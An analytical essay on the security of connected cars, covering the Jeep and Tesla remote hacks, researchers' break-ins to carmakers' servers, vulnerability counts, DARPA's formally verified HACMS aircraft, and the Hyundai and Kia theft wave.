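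Some of the more alarming effects worked only at low speed, which many readers probably missed. *Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*, a warning the FBI issued with NHTSA in March 2016, grouped the effects by speed. The researchers could shut off the engine, disable the brakes or turn the steering wheel only at 5 to 10 miles an hour. At any speed they could work the door locks, turn signals, radio and air conditioning, and falsify the rev counter. At the time of the *Wired* story they could steer only in reverse. But the FBI's list omits the transmission, which the attack disabled while the reporter was driving in highway traffic, so the attack could still do harm on a fast road.

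Valasek and Miller estimated that hundreds of thousands of vehicles were vulnerable, while Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million. A recall covers every car that might have the defect, so 1.4 million is not a count of the cars the researchers could have taken over, although Miller later used it as one.

In 2016 the pair demonstrated new attacks on the same Jeep, this time with a laptop plugged into the diagnostic port throughout. Fiat Chrysler replied, according to Digital Trends, that somebody had put the car back to an older version of its software. The old objection that the attack needed a cable was fair here. Miller later said they could control steering and braking "at speed" after "some further research". He was probably referring to this work, and if so, it should not count as a remote result.

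### A Tesla with the latest software, 2016

Tesla could already repair its cars' software over the air, which most of its rivals were still only planning to do. Keen Security Lab, a research group at the Chinese internet company Tencent, studied the Model S for several months. In September 2016 its *Car Hacking Research* (2016) reported remote control of an unmodified car running the latest software, both parked and moving. The demonstration video showed the researchers applying the brakes of a moving car, switching on its wipers and opening its boot, according to Fortune (2016). Tesla confirmed the vulnerabilities.

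Tesla sent out a fix within ten days of receiving Keen's report. In a statement that the security firm Sophos reproduced, Tesla said the attack worked only when the car was nearby and someone was using its web browser. Those restrictions make the result less sweeping than the one on the Jeep. *Free-Fall* (Nie, Liu and Du, 2017), Keen's later account, is broader and reports that the team could get in over Wi-Fi or the mobile network.

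### The isolation claim after the Jeep

The Auto Alliance had said in December 2013 that control systems were isolated from functions such as navigation and satellite radio. Chrysler was a member, as Claims Journal noted at the time. The claim was false for the Jeep, a 2014 model whose radio was connected to both of the car's CAN buses, including the one for the brakes, steering and transmission. It was also false for the sedan that Checkoway and colleagues attacked.

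Chrysler did have a barrier in place, however, since the radio chip that the researchers reached first could not send messages to the control units. Miller told Krisher that getting from that chip to one that could took three months of a project that lasted about a year. The Alliance had also made the more modest claim that built-in features "help protect safety critical systems", and the Jeep attack is consistent with that claim.

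Miller (2019), in *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car*, explained that the Jeep and the Model S both had a gateway between the entertainment unit and the rest of the car. Both gateways accepted new software without checking where it came from, so the attackers got past them by replacing their software. Miller doubted that he and Valasek would have gone on to reach the brakes if the Jeep's gateway had made that check, so they would probably have published only a break-in to the radio.

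The experiment showed that the separation failed in one model, and it presumably fails in others with the same radio. This does not refute isolation as a principle, and Miller still recommended segregated networks. The CERT Coordination Center's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015), a public notice about the Jeep flaw, also advised makers to isolate safety-critical systems or carefully limit access to them.

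Checkoway and colleagues had already rejected complete separation in 2011 because too many features need the connection. Stefan Savage, a member of that team, gave Krisher the example of doors that unlock after a crash. If designers can't remove the connection, security depends on how well the gateway resists attack.

In September 2016, Tesla began to require digital signatures, the check that Miller thought would have stopped him. Less than a year later, in July 2017, Keen Security Lab's *New Car Hacking Research* (2017) reported that the lab had bypassed the check and could again send any message to the car's control units. The check may still have made the lab's work much harder. Tesla confirmed the flaws and had already updated most of its active cars.

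Keen's announcement came 12 days after Elon Musk assured US governors that intruders could not reach a Tesla's motor or brakes. The only effect Keen named in writing was a light show, demonstrated on a Model X. But the group also claimed arbitrary control over the car's control units, so Musk's statement is hard to defend for any car that had not yet received that month's update.

None of this tests the Alliance's other promise, of security "from the first stages of design", because the industry has a five-year lead time. The basic design of a 2014 Jeep was under way around 2009, before Koscher and colleagues had published their research.

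### What five models can and cannot establish

From 2010 to 2016 these teams demonstrated control over five models: the sedan, the Escape, the Prius, the Jeep and the Model S. That disproves any claim that no car can be hijacked remotely, but it doesn't show what share of cars was vulnerable. Valasek and Miller picked the Jeep because it looked easy, and researchers who fail to get into a car seldom publish the failure. Miller had hoped that releasing the tools and more than 300 pages of papers would bring other groups into the field. By 2019 he thought that only Keen had produced similar work.

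The attacks also took far more work than an ordinary thief could manage. Valasek and Miller spent nine months on the Ford and the Toyota before starting their year on the Jeep. "Some teenager is not going to do this," Miller told Krisher, and he considered a large-scale attack unlikely because so few people had both the skill and the motive. But someone with a working attack on one Jeep can use it on other Jeeps with the same software with little extra effort, though he would have to redo much of the work for a Toyota.

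None of these experiments measured how likely a real attack was. Checkoway and colleagues knew of no attacks outside research. They thought attackers had plausible motives for theft and eavesdropping, but called scenarios of war and terrorism "highly speculative". NHTSA, however, judged the likelihood of exploitation "great" in the case of the Jeep, partly because the researchers were about to publish most of their methods. Miller's estimate and NHTSA's are both judgements about people's motives, and a successful demonstration doesn't show which was right.

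Fiat Chrysler said in 2015 that it knew of no unauthorised remote hack of any of its vehicles in the real world. That is probably true, but the company had little way of knowing. Miller recalled that he and Valasek attacked the Jeep hundreds of times and reprogrammed its control units tens of times. The attack left almost no forensic evidence, and the car never reported a problem to Chrysler.

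## Later research: company servers, hacking contests and counts of reported flaws

From 2022, researchers broke into company servers and sent cars the commands that owners normally send from their phones. This took far less work than the Jeep attack and reached far more cars. Vulnerabilities seemed to have moved out of the car rather than disappeared, but this is hard to test because the other evidence comes from paid hacking contests and databases of reported flaws, which both depend on where people choose to look.

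### Commands the car was built to obey

In autumn 2022, while visiting the University of Maryland, the security researcher Sam Curry and some friends experimented with the app for the campus's electric scooters. They set off the horns and headlights of all the scooters for 15 minutes. The group reported this to the manufacturer and then turned to cars, since nearly every car made in the previous five years had similar remote functions.

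In *Web Hackers vs. The Auto Industry* (January 2023), Curry listed vulnerabilities of widely varying seriousness at 16 car brands and three companies that sell connected services for vehicles. At Toyota, the researchers could see the names and loan status of the finance arm's customers, but Curry listed no control over cars. At Kia, Honda, Nissan, Infiniti and Acura, anyone who knew a car's identification number could have located the car, unlocked it and started or stopped its engine. At Hyundai and Genesis, the owner's email address was enough. Mercedes-Benz's security team at first misunderstood the finding and asked the researchers to demonstrate more of its impact, so they showed that they could get into hundreds of internal applications.

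The largest finding concerned Spireon, whose tracking devices let lenders, businesses and public services, including police forces and ambulance services, follow and manage their vehicles. Curry's group got administrator access to a system that could unlock an estimated 15.5 million vehicles or disable their starters. The group demonstrated this access without sending such commands to the fleet. Even so, it came closer to a fleet-wide attack than anything the researchers of 2010 to 2016 had shown, and it did not require a flaw in any car.

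Kia was vulnerable again in June 2024. Curry wrote in *Hacking Kia* that an attacker who entered a car's number plate could control its remote functions about 30 seconds later, whether or not the owner paid for Kia's connected service. The attacker could also add himself as a second user without the owner noticing. SoS-VO's *Millions of Kia Cars Were Vulnerable to Remote Hacking* dates the repair to mid-August, about two months after the flaw was reported.

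According to Curry's list of affected Kias, an attacker could locate and unlock every listed model from 2022 to 2025, but could do no more than locate most of the 2018 models. The Auto Alliance had promised security "from the first stages of design", which should have made cars sold from about 2018 harder to break into than older ones, but here the newer cars were more exposed. The older cars presumably couldn't receive the commands, and each remote function that Kia added was one more thing an intruder on its servers could use, so the difference doesn't mean that Kia's programmers had become careless.

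Subaru's case shows that a company can protect its customer app well but neglect its staff website. Curry reports in *Hacking Subaru* that he tested the app in November 2024, using his mother's 2023 Impreza, and found no way in. He and another researcher, Shubham Shah, then found a website for Subaru's staff and took over an employee's account. The account let them unlock, start and stop any connected Subaru in the United States, Canada and Japan. They could also see everywhere a car had been in the past year, to within five metres, which came to about 1,600 positions for the Impreza.

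With a friend's permission, the researchers used the staff site to add themselves to her account and unlock her car. She received no message about either. *Hackers Were Able to Remotely Hijack and Track Certain Subaru Models* (Smith, 2025) reproduces Subaru's statement, which stressed that the researchers had authorisation from their friends and relatives and that nobody had compromised customer accounts.

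Curry thought the break-in technique would be familiar to most security professionals. He was more struck by how much an ordinary employee could see. A young worker in Texas could look up the billing details of a car in California without setting off an alarm, because such lookups were part of the job. Dealers can have similar access. A talk at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2025, summarised in InfoconDB's *Unexpected Connections*, described flaws in one large carmaker's dealer platform that let an outsider create an administrator account for the whole country, then use it to find a car by its owner's name and get access to its remote controls.

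### The November 2026 report

On 7 November 2026 Curry and Shah published two accounts of breaking into the login systems of two car brands, which they left unnamed at the makers' request. An administrator page on the US servers still accepted the default password, although the software supplier had told operators in its guide to remove or protect that page. The Hacker News' *Default 'admin:admin' Server Password Helps Researchers Hack Two Automakers* (2026) reports that the researchers could open a session as any customer on those servers. They used this to unlock a test car, start and stop its engine, and lock the doors, with the owner standing beside it.

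Press accounts give different dates because the researchers described two separate pieces of work. The Hacker News dates the US tests to February 2026. Shah (2026), in *unlocking any car from X brand in most of the world*, describes work on Australian systems that he and Curry began in July. They got into those systems with administrator credentials that were meant for a test system and that someone had left in publicly readable code. Mascellino (2026), in *Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars*, distinguishes the two and notes that Shah did not say when he reported the Australian flaws or whether the company had fixed them. Shah's title is broader than the evidence, since the two accounts together cover cars in Australia, the United States and Canada.

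| Systems | Found | Cars within reach | Repair | Known misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kia | June 2024 | Millions | About two months | None, according to Kia |
| Subaru | November 2024 | Connected cars in the US, Canada and Japan | About 16 hours after the report | None, according to Curry |
| Two unnamed brands, US servers | February 2026 | Connected cars of any customer on the servers | About two hours | Unknown |
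| Unnamed brand, Australian servers | July 2026 | Connected cars in Australia | Unknown | Unknown |

The companies deserve credit for the fast repairs. Fixing a flaw on a server protects every car without any owner having to visit a garage or accept an update. But in February the makers learned that outsiders could get administrator access to their US login servers, and five months later the same researchers got administrator access to a login server in Australia that ran the same supplier's software. The flaws were different, but a thorough check after the first report should have included the second server.

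Shah also noticed that the company had put a lot of work into filters to block access to that server. He suspected that the company knew how fragile the server was and had kept it online for some business reason. The filters delayed the researchers for days but didn't keep them out.

A company is more likely to detect misuse on a server, which can record every command and lookup, than in a car. Kia's assurance that nobody had exploited its flaws is therefore more credible than Fiat Chrysler's similar one about the Jeep. It still depends on somebody recognizing malicious entries in the logs, and a stalker using a stolen staff account would look much like an employee answering a customer's question. The Hacker News and Mascellino note that neither account from November 2026 shows whether anyone else had found the way in.

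### Location data and a Bluetooth warning

In December 2024 it emerged that a fault in a cloud service had left data from about 800,000 Volkswagen Group electric cars open to anyone on the internet for several months. The cars were Volkswagens, Audis, Seats and Skodas. *Cloudy View of Auto's Weak Spot* (gHale, 2026) reports that precise positions were linked to owners' email addresses, phone numbers and home addresses. Anyone who read the data could therefore learn where a particular owner lived, and when and where they had driven, without sending a command to the car. A whistleblower tipped off a group of ethical hackers, and according to gHale, the company closed the leak before attackers exploited it.

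A flawless control unit would have made no difference to the owners, because the car collected and sent the data as designed. The leak supports Stuart McClure's view that customer records were much easier to reach than brakes, but it doesn't show that criminals went after the records first, as he had predicted.

Cars themselves still had flaws. In July, *Experts warn 2.2 million cars could be at risk of hijacking* (Cawley, 2026) reported a warning about attacks over Bluetooth. The 2.2 million figure counts cars that could be at risk, not cars that have been attacked. An attacker using Bluetooth has to be near each car, so the danger is very different from that of a break-in at Spireon, even though headlines about both cite millions of cars.

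### Pwn2Own Automotive, 2024 to 2026

Pwn2Own Automotive is a yearly contest in Tokyo at which teams win money for breaking into products through flaws the makers don't yet know about. Its targets have included Tesla's in-car computers, entertainment units that owners fit themselves, and chargers for electric cars. VicOne's *From Bug Bounty to Battlefield* reports 49 new flaws in 2024, 49 in 2025 and 76 in 2026. In 2026, contestants had passed 49 by the second day. VicOne, which sells security products to the car industry, attributes the increase to the growing complexity of connected vehicles.

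A higher total doesn't show that products became less secure. The organiser chooses the targets and sets the prizes, and teams put their effort where they expect to win. If the organiser adds another brand of charger, the total can rise without any product having become worse. It can also rise because more teams enter or the same teams get better. Teams also have a reason to save up flaws during the year, because a flaw that the maker fixes before the contest wins nothing. For the same reasons, the two equal totals of 49 don't show that security stayed the same.

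A contest can also make a product look safer than it is. A team that needs two flaws to take over a device has no reason to look for a third, and teams may all skip a target if the prize is small. A car that no team hacks may therefore be well protected, or the teams may have decided it wasn't worth their time.

The results are more useful as a minimum count of the flaws that makers had missed. In January 2026 outside teams working against a deadline still found 76. Many were in accessories and chargers rather than in the controls of a car, so the total is weak evidence about the security of steering and brakes. The contest also gives makers the details of each flaw, so they can repair it before criminals find it.

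### Did reported flaws become rarer?

The longest series of counts comes from *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities* (2025), by Srijita Basu and Miroslaw Staron of Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg. They searched the US National Vulnerability Database, a public register that gives each reported flaw a number, a description and a severity score. They began with 172 search terms, but many matched the wrong entries, so they refined the search to find "car" but not "card", for example. Researchers then read the results and removed false matches, such as a flaw whose description used "vehicle" to mean a method of attack.

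This left 1,663 vulnerabilities from January 2018 to September 2024. Basu and Staron assigned each one to the part of the system where it arose. The table below combines their smaller categories, and its totals add up to three fewer than their overall figure.

| Year | Chips and embedded software | External applications | Carmakers' and suppliers' development software | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
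| 2018 | 134 | 9 | 10 | 22 | 175 |
| 2019 | 334 | 3 | 8 | 18 | 363 |
| 2020 | 226 | 11 | 23 | 35 | 295 |
| 2021 | 209 | 41 | 17 | 30 | 297 |
| 2022 | 95 | 77 | 15 | 52 | 239 |
| 2023 | 22 | 53 | 41 | 58 | 174 |
| 2024 (to September) | 1 | 38 | 41 | 37 | 117 |

The total in the last column fell by half between 2019 and 2023 only because fewer chip flaws were reported. Basu and Staron trace the 2019 peak to a large number of reports about Qualcomm chips. Excluding chips, reported flaws rose from 41 in 2018 to 152 in 2023, with another 116 in the first nine months of 2024.

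Flaws in car chips also probably did not fall from 334 a year to one. Cars did not stop using such chips, and the way companies describe and report these flaws may have changed. *An AUTOSAR-Aligned Architectural Study of Vulnerabilities in Automotive SoC Software* (Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues, 2025), by the same research group, describes another search that included the names of particular chips. It found 1,113 chip vulnerabilities from 2018 to February 2025, somewhat more than the 1,021 in the table. The paper also states that nearly 67 percent of reported car software flaws over eight years concerned chips, compared with about 61 percent in the table. On either figure, most of the known flaws were inside the car.

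The kinds of mistake also changed. The database had 47 flaws in 2019 in which a program read past the end of its stored data, a typical fault in chip software, and only one in 2024. Cases of SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a website form and the server runs them, rose from 10 in the four years to 2021 to 77 in the period after that. Web developers have known how to prevent SQL injection for decades, but carmakers or their suppliers repeated the mistake when carmakers moved into web software.

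### The study of 413 flaws

On 12 September 2026, Basu, Staron and three colleagues published a second study in *Software Quality Journal*, covering 413 vulnerabilities reported from January 2022 to September 2024. Öz (2026) reports in *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected* that 36.2 percent were in external applications, 23.5 percent in chips and embedded software, and 14.8 percent in telematics. Basu said that the share in apps, websites and cloud services had "nearly tripled" compared with earlier work on 2010 to 2019. To check whether the increase came only from sorting the flaws differently, the team applied the older study's method to the new records, and the share still rose.

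The University of Gothenburg's *Your car's weakest spot may not be in the car* (2026) says that vulnerabilities have shifted from the car's own systems to apps and cloud services. But a change in shares can't show that the car became safer as the apps became more dangerous, which "shifted" suggests. If chip makers report fewer flaws, every other category's share rises, even if the number of flaws in apps stays the same.

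In Basu and Staron's yearly figures, external applications made up about 6 percent of reported flaws from 2018 to 2021 and 32 percent after that. Without the chip flaws, the share for external applications rose from 28 to 41 percent, so part of the apparent shift comes from the collapse in chip reports. Reports about external applications also rose, from an average of 16 a year to about 60.

Even that increase doesn't necessarily mean that drivers are in more danger. The category includes car rental, dealership, parking and insurance software along with the apps that unlock cars. A flaw in a rental firm's booking page counts the same as one in the server that can start a million engines. Many of the most serious flaws may also be missing. When a company repairs its own website, nobody outside has to install anything, so such flaws often never get an entry. This makes the database a poor guide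 to the kind of weakness that Curry and Shah found.

*Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that about 45 percent of the 413 flaws had a high severity rating. The rating describes how bad the consequences could be and how easy an attack would be, not whether one has happened. Öz reports that only 17 car-related flaws from those years appeared in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, though attackers can use a flaw without anyone noticing. Basu told Öz that the results don't show what share of cars someone could hack.

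Developers build much of their software from libraries, ready-made pieces of code that many products share. The team also ran five scanning tools on 20 open-source projects used in cars or in their development, and found 827 vulnerable libraries. As Nordqvist notes, finding a vulnerable library in a project doesn't prove that every vehicle using related software contains an exploitable version of that library. But one flawed library can affect several carmakers at once, and a carmaker that tests only its own code may miss the flaw.

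Most of the 413 flaws were introduced during coding or, less often, during design. Basu advised that security "should be built in from the beginning and tested throughout a vehicle's lifetime". The Auto Alliance had said in 2013 that its members were already doing nearly the same thing.

### Why a rising count may mean more searching

Other counts differ. VicOne's *Shifting Gears* (2025) found that 83 percent of a decade's flaws were in onboard systems. PCA Cyber Security, another security firm, analysed 345 flaws for the second quarter of 2026 alone, twice as many as Basu and Staron found for the whole of 2023. Differences this large must come partly from what each group counts as a car flaw. Basu's two studies also differ, with 530 flaws in the first and 413 in the second for the same 33 months.

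The headline of PCA's report, *Automotive cyber vulnerabilities more than double in Q2* (Mitchell, 2026), is broader than the count behind it. The figures in the text are for high-severity flaws, which rose from 75 in the first quarter to 161 in the second. A change over one quarter is weak evidence in any case, because a single supplier can cause it by publishing a batch of reports, as happened with Qualcomm's chips in 2019.

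A flaw enters the count when somebody finds it and makes it public, and a contest such as Pwn2Own can add 76 in a few days. The Gothenburg team found that chip makers differ in how openly they report flaws, so an honest company may look worse than a secretive one. A rising count can be good news if it means that researchers are finding existing flaws and makers are fixing them.

The same reasoning limits what a falling count can prove. To find out whether cars were getting safer, someone would have to give equally skilled teams the same time with comparable cars from, say, 2014, 2019 and 2024, and publish the failed attempts along with the successful ones. None of these studies did that. They support the narrower conclusion that researchers found serious flaws in every period, and that a growing number were in software outside the car.

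### What "robust" software in the car left out

Toyota was answering a question about wireless attacks on the car when it called its systems "robust and secure" in 2013. The Alliance's statement about isolation and Elon Musk's about brakes concerned what an intruder could do once inside a vehicle's systems. The server research doesn't refute any of these statements. Curry and his colleagues unlocked cars and started engines, but they did not steer a moving car or work its brakes, and they were mostly not trying to. Isolation may have worked as intended in every car they accessed.

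Better software in the car would not have prevented these attacks, because the commands came from the maker's own server. A car that receives a valid "unlock" command from that server cannot detect that a thief sent it. The assurances had concentrated on the car itself, but its security also depends on customer accounts, staff websites, dealers, suppliers and the databases where they all store what the car reports.

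The digital signatures in Brad Templeton's plan would stop a stranger from impersonating headquarters but not, as he acknowledged, an intruder who had taken over the server there. Less technical measures would have limited the damage at Subaru. Employees who answer billing questions don't need the ability to unlock cars in three countries, and owners could be notified whenever somebody new gains access to their cars. Human checks like those in General Motors' stolen-vehicle service protect drivers only if the server can't act until they are completed, because otherwise an intruder with administrator access could skip them.

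The access to Spireon raised the more serious possibility of malicious updates, which had worried Templeton most. Curry listed the power to change the software on the company's tracking devices. Whether altered software could have interfered with a moving vehicle would depend on how an installer had wired in the tracker and how well the car's other control units were isolated from it.

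## Trials of systems built to resist attack

The cars and servers that researchers broke into were ordinary products, so those results don't show how well a vehicle could resist attack if its engineers put security first. A US military research programme tried to find out by rebuilding a small drone and a full-sized helicopter and hiring professionals to attack them. Its results are the best evidence for the carmakers' claim that isolation can protect a vehicle's controls.

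### What formal verification proves

DARPA, which had funded Valasek and Miller's work on the Ford and the Toyota, ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) from 2012 to 2017. The programme relied on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that code meets its specification, an exact description of what the code should do.

Ordinary testing tries a program on some inputs, whereas a proof covers all of them. If a program has room for a 100-byte message, a tester could send it ten thousand messages and never try one that overruns the space and gives an attacker a way in. A proof can establish that no message of any length will overrun the space. For a whole program, engineers prove that the specification allows every possible behaviour of the code, and a computer checks each step of the proof.

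The most important verified program in HACMS was seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system and has full control of the hardware, and a microkernel is a kernel pared down to the essentials. Other software runs on top of seL4 in separate components. A component needs a "capability", a pass that the kernel holds and checks, before it can use a piece of memory or send a message to another component. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by seL4's developers, reports proofs that no component can gain more access than the system's designers gave it, and that none can change another's data without permission. In a stricter configuration, none can obtain another's data either, although the proof does not cover information leaked through timing.

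This lets a maker run old, insecure software next to critical software. An attacker who takes over the insecure part can affect the rest only through the channels the designers opened. The Jeep's gateway served a similar purpose, but it failed because Valasek and Miller could replace its software.

### A drone and a helicopter, before and after

The drone was a hobbyist's quadcopter, and the helicopter was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, which is 32 feet long and can fly with or without a pilot. DARPA hired a "red team" of professional attackers, led by Draper Laboratory, and gave it the design documents and source code, which few real attackers would have. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, explain that the programme concentrated on remote attacks because a single one can hit many vehicles at once. All three managed the programme at some point, so they had a stake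 in its success.

DARPA's own case study, *HACMS*, says Boeing's engineers were confident that nobody could hack the original helicopter. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the red team broke into it within an hour. The red team could have crashed the helicopter or flown it anywhere. It also took control of the quadcopter in flight.

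The researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. They proved that the new software had no memory errors such as the overrun described above and would discard any message that was malformed or did not come from an authorised sender. The red team spent six weeks looking for a way in by radio and found none.

In the next, harder trial, the researchers ran seL4 on the computer that communicates with the ground and left the camera software in an ordinary, unverified Linux system on the same machine. They gave the red team full control of that Linux system, as if the team had already broken into it.

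| Trial | What the red team had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original aircraft | Six weeks, documents and source code | Control of both |
| Rebuilt quadcopter | The same, attacking by radio | No way in |
| Both aircraft with seL4 | The same, plus full control of the camera's Linux system | Could not get out of that system |
| Helicopter in flight, February 2017 | Malicious camera software and an infected USB stick | Some subsystems failed, but the flight stayed safe |

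Boeing's own engineers did most of the work on the helicopter, and a safety pilot on board during the last trial noticed no difference in how it handled. This suggests that carmakers could add this kind of protection to an existing vehicle without replacing all its software or employing a team of mathematicians.

DARPA also took the quadcopter to the DEF CON hacker conference in 2021 and challenged attendees to steal it. They failed, according to the seL4 project. This is weaker evidence than the red team's work because the conference lasts only a few days.

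### What the proofs left out

Cofer and colleagues quote the red team's conclusion that it found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or breaches of isolation in the verified components it assessed at the end. But the red team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), also says that the finished vehicles still had vulnerabilities. Some came from specifications that did not describe what the designers wanted. The testers got an aircraft to leave the area its software was meant to keep it in. They also found a way to make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because its designers had misjudged how quickly it could slow down. Other weaknesses were in communications, much of which DARPA had excluded from the programme, and in the work of developers who overestimated what the tools guaranteed.

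DARPA's case study nevertheless states that "the system has yet to be successfully hacked". This claim fits what the red team found about seL4's barriers, but it is too strong for the vehicles as a whole, since most people would count sending an aircraft out of its permitted area as a successful hack.

A proof also holds only if its assumptions are true. Fisher and colleagues give the example of CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions). A researcher who tested compilers with randomly generated programs found bugs in CompCert, but only in a part that the proof did not cover and in its description of the hardware. After six years of computing time, he had found no errors in the verified part, though he had found errors in every other compiler he tested.

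HACMS assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that attackers had no physical access to the vehicle, and it did not try to prevent radio jamming. Its most important assumption for connected cars was that an authorised user may give any command, even one that destroys the aircraft. Cofer and colleagues write that if an attacker takes over such a user's identity, "no straightforward mitigation is possible". Curry and Shah did this when they used a Subaru employee's account, and running seL4 in every control unit would not have stopped them from unlocking a car's doors. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) makes a similar objection to the drone's autopilot, which rejects malformed messages but obeys harmful ones that are valid.

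### Miller and Valasek on self-driving fleets

In August 2018 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek told the Black Hat security conference that fleets of self-driving taxis had security advantages over private cars. They gave design reasons for this, not results from a hostile trial. Several of their reasons resemble Waymo's and Brad Templeton's plans to limit cars' connections.

According to SC Magazine's *Black Hat USA 2018* (2018), Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek had removed the Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and entertainment unit from Cruise's cars. A taxi company can leave these out because passengers can do without them on a 15-minute ride. The cars also opened their own connections to the company and refused incoming ones, which the Jeep that the pair hacked in 2015 had accepted.

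The company also keeps the cars, so staff can inspect them and install software when they return to its garage, and strangers have little chance to tamper with them. In a talk the next year, summarised in *Charlie Miller* (McLellan, 2019), Miller added that a fleet operator could remove the diagnostic port and lock the bonnet. The cars would run only software digitally signed by the maker. Miller also expected attacks to stand out because so little data normally moves inside a car.

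The Register's *Say what you will about self-driving cars* (2018) reports that the operator could order the car to pull over and shut down if something looked wrong. Like OnStar's slowdown, this safeguard is also a remote control, and an intruder with access to the operator's servers might use it to stop every taxi in a city.

Miller and Valasek had reservations of their own. Most self-driving cars were ordinary models with sensors and computers added, so a flaw in the original car could undermine everything added to it. The new computers used Ethernet, a standard office network with no built-in encryption, and still had to send commands to the CAN bus through a gateway. Dark Reading's *Miller & Valasek* lists the operator's fleet management and software update services among possible targets. Custody of the cars does not protect those services, and an attacker who controlled the update service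 might not need to go near a car. Miller also said that the stakes were higher without a steering wheel, because the driver of the Jeep at least had a chance to resist.

Valasek said the aim was to make an attack too expensive to be worth doing. Justin Lynch, who covered the talk for Fifth Domain, quotes him as calling the strategy "security through obscurity", which normally means relying on attackers not knowing how a system works. HACMS had instead assumed that attackers would know, and handed over its source code. But the phrase doesn't describe most of Cruise's measures well. For example, a car without a Bluetooth radio can't be attacked over Bluetooth, whether or not attackers know the radio is missing.

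Miller and Valasek both worked for Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that needed the public to trust driverless taxis. Valasek acknowledged that a hack of one company's car would hurt them all. But Miller had recommended signed software, better-separated networks and a smaller attack surface before he joined Cruise, in an interview summarised in Boing Boing's *Securing driverless taxis is going to be really, really hard* (2017). His advice stayed much the same while his tone became more optimistic, so his job is more likely to have influenced his tone than his advice.

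Their optimism also did not extend to the cars most people buy. They left out privately owned self-driving cars, which would bring back many of the entry points they had removed.

### The immobilisers that Hyundai and Kia left out

Private cars have had engine immobilisers for decades. An immobiliser is a simple security device that stops a car from starting unless it detects the right key, usually through a chip inside the key. It needs no internet connection, and most types switch themselves on. The 2011 research team got past one, but that took far more skill than most car thieves have.

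Most carmakers fitted immobilisers as standard, while Hyundai and Kia often left them out of the cars they sold in the United States. IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024), from an American road safety institute, gives the share of models that had one as standard:

| Model year | Hyundai and Kia | All other brands |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 17% | 92% |
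| 2022 | 84% | 96% |

For years this seemed to make little difference. Before 2020, theft claims for the two brands were close to the national average, according to *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses associated with the anti-theft software* (2025) from HLDI, the institute's insurance data arm. Then videos on social media showed how to steal the cars. HLDI estimated that theft claims for Hyundais and Kias in Wisconsin were more than 30 times as frequent in 2021 as in 2019. Nationally, the two brands' theft claims reached a yearly rate of 11.7 per 1,000 insured cars in the second half of 2023, more than eight times the rate for other brands.

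The cars had been just as easy to steal in 2015, but few thieves knew the method then. Owners therefore could not judge how secure their cars were from the low theft rate.

In February 2023 the companies began offering a software update that prevents the car from starting without a key in the ignition. HLDI compared updated cars with eligible cars that had not received it, adjusting for the model, the state, the driver's age and other factors. Updated cars had 46 percent fewer theft claims and 52 percent fewer thefts of the whole vehicle. They also had 50 percent more vandalism claims, probably because thieves damaged the cars breaking in but could not start them.

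These figures may overstate the update's effect, since owners who get it may also park more carefully. They may also understate it, because thieves can't always tell which cars have the update and may have been discouraged from trying any Hyundai or Kia. HLDI saw signs of this in 2024, when thefts of cars without the update also fell, narrowing the gap between the two groups from 53 percent in the data to the end of 2023.

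The update only partly made up for the missing part. It works only if the driver locks the car with the remote control, and many people use the switch on the door instead. Some versions of the cars couldn't take the update because they had no alarm system.

### Why strong protection stayed rare in consumer cars

Proving software correct takes a lot of work. According to Fisher and colleagues, seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code and took two person-years to design and write. Proving it correct took 11 more, and the proof runs to about 480,000 lines. At that rate, verifying the 100 million lines in some modern cars would take 110,000 person-years. A 2006 study estimated that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in such methods.

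Fisher and colleagues advise makers to verify only the parts that everything else depends on. A carmaker could also reuse seL4, whose code and proof are free. seL4's developers claim in their article that building systems this way can cost less than traditional testing. They have an interest in saying so, but HACMS supports the idea that a small verified core can protect a much larger system.

Supply chains are a harder obstacle. The HACMS researchers could read and rewrite most of the code that mattered, while GAO's interviewees said carmakers often couldn't see their suppliers' software. Writing code and its proof together is also much easier than proving something about finished code, so a carmaker would have to require proofs before its suppliers began work. Even on the helicopter, Boeing kept an unverified commercial operating system on the flight computer because the hardware required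 it. The team accepted this because that computer had no direct connection to the outside world.

Some features that buyers want, such as remote unlocking, also need a connection. Cruise could remove features, but a carmaker that sold a family car without Bluetooth would probably lose customers.

Adoption has been slow for these reasons. DARPA has since applied the HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving military trucks, but *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* notes that the drone's autopilot "has not seen widespread adoption". DARPA's later PROVERS programme is meant to make such tools usable by ordinary software developers, according to Collins Aerospace (2024), one of the companies involved.

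HACMS shows that engineers can build a vehicle that keeps a serious break-in from spreading. Carmakers' public assurances were about what companies would build, which also depends on what customers pay for and what the law requires. Two large carmakers left immobilisers out of many models for more than a decade, even though immobilisers required no proofs or rare experts and nearly every competitor fitted them.

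Fisher and colleagues suggest that verification might become a good investment if companies had to pay for the damage their faulty software causes. Hyundai and Kia may have to pay for thefts linked to a missing part, since a federal appeals court revived litigation over them in September 2026. Leong (2026) suggests in *Kia And Hyundai's Theft Mess Could Turn Into A $1B Legal Pileup* that the litigation could cost a billion dollars. The oldest cars eligible for the update were about 15 years old when the court ruled.

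## Recalls and repairs: did the fixes reach the cars?

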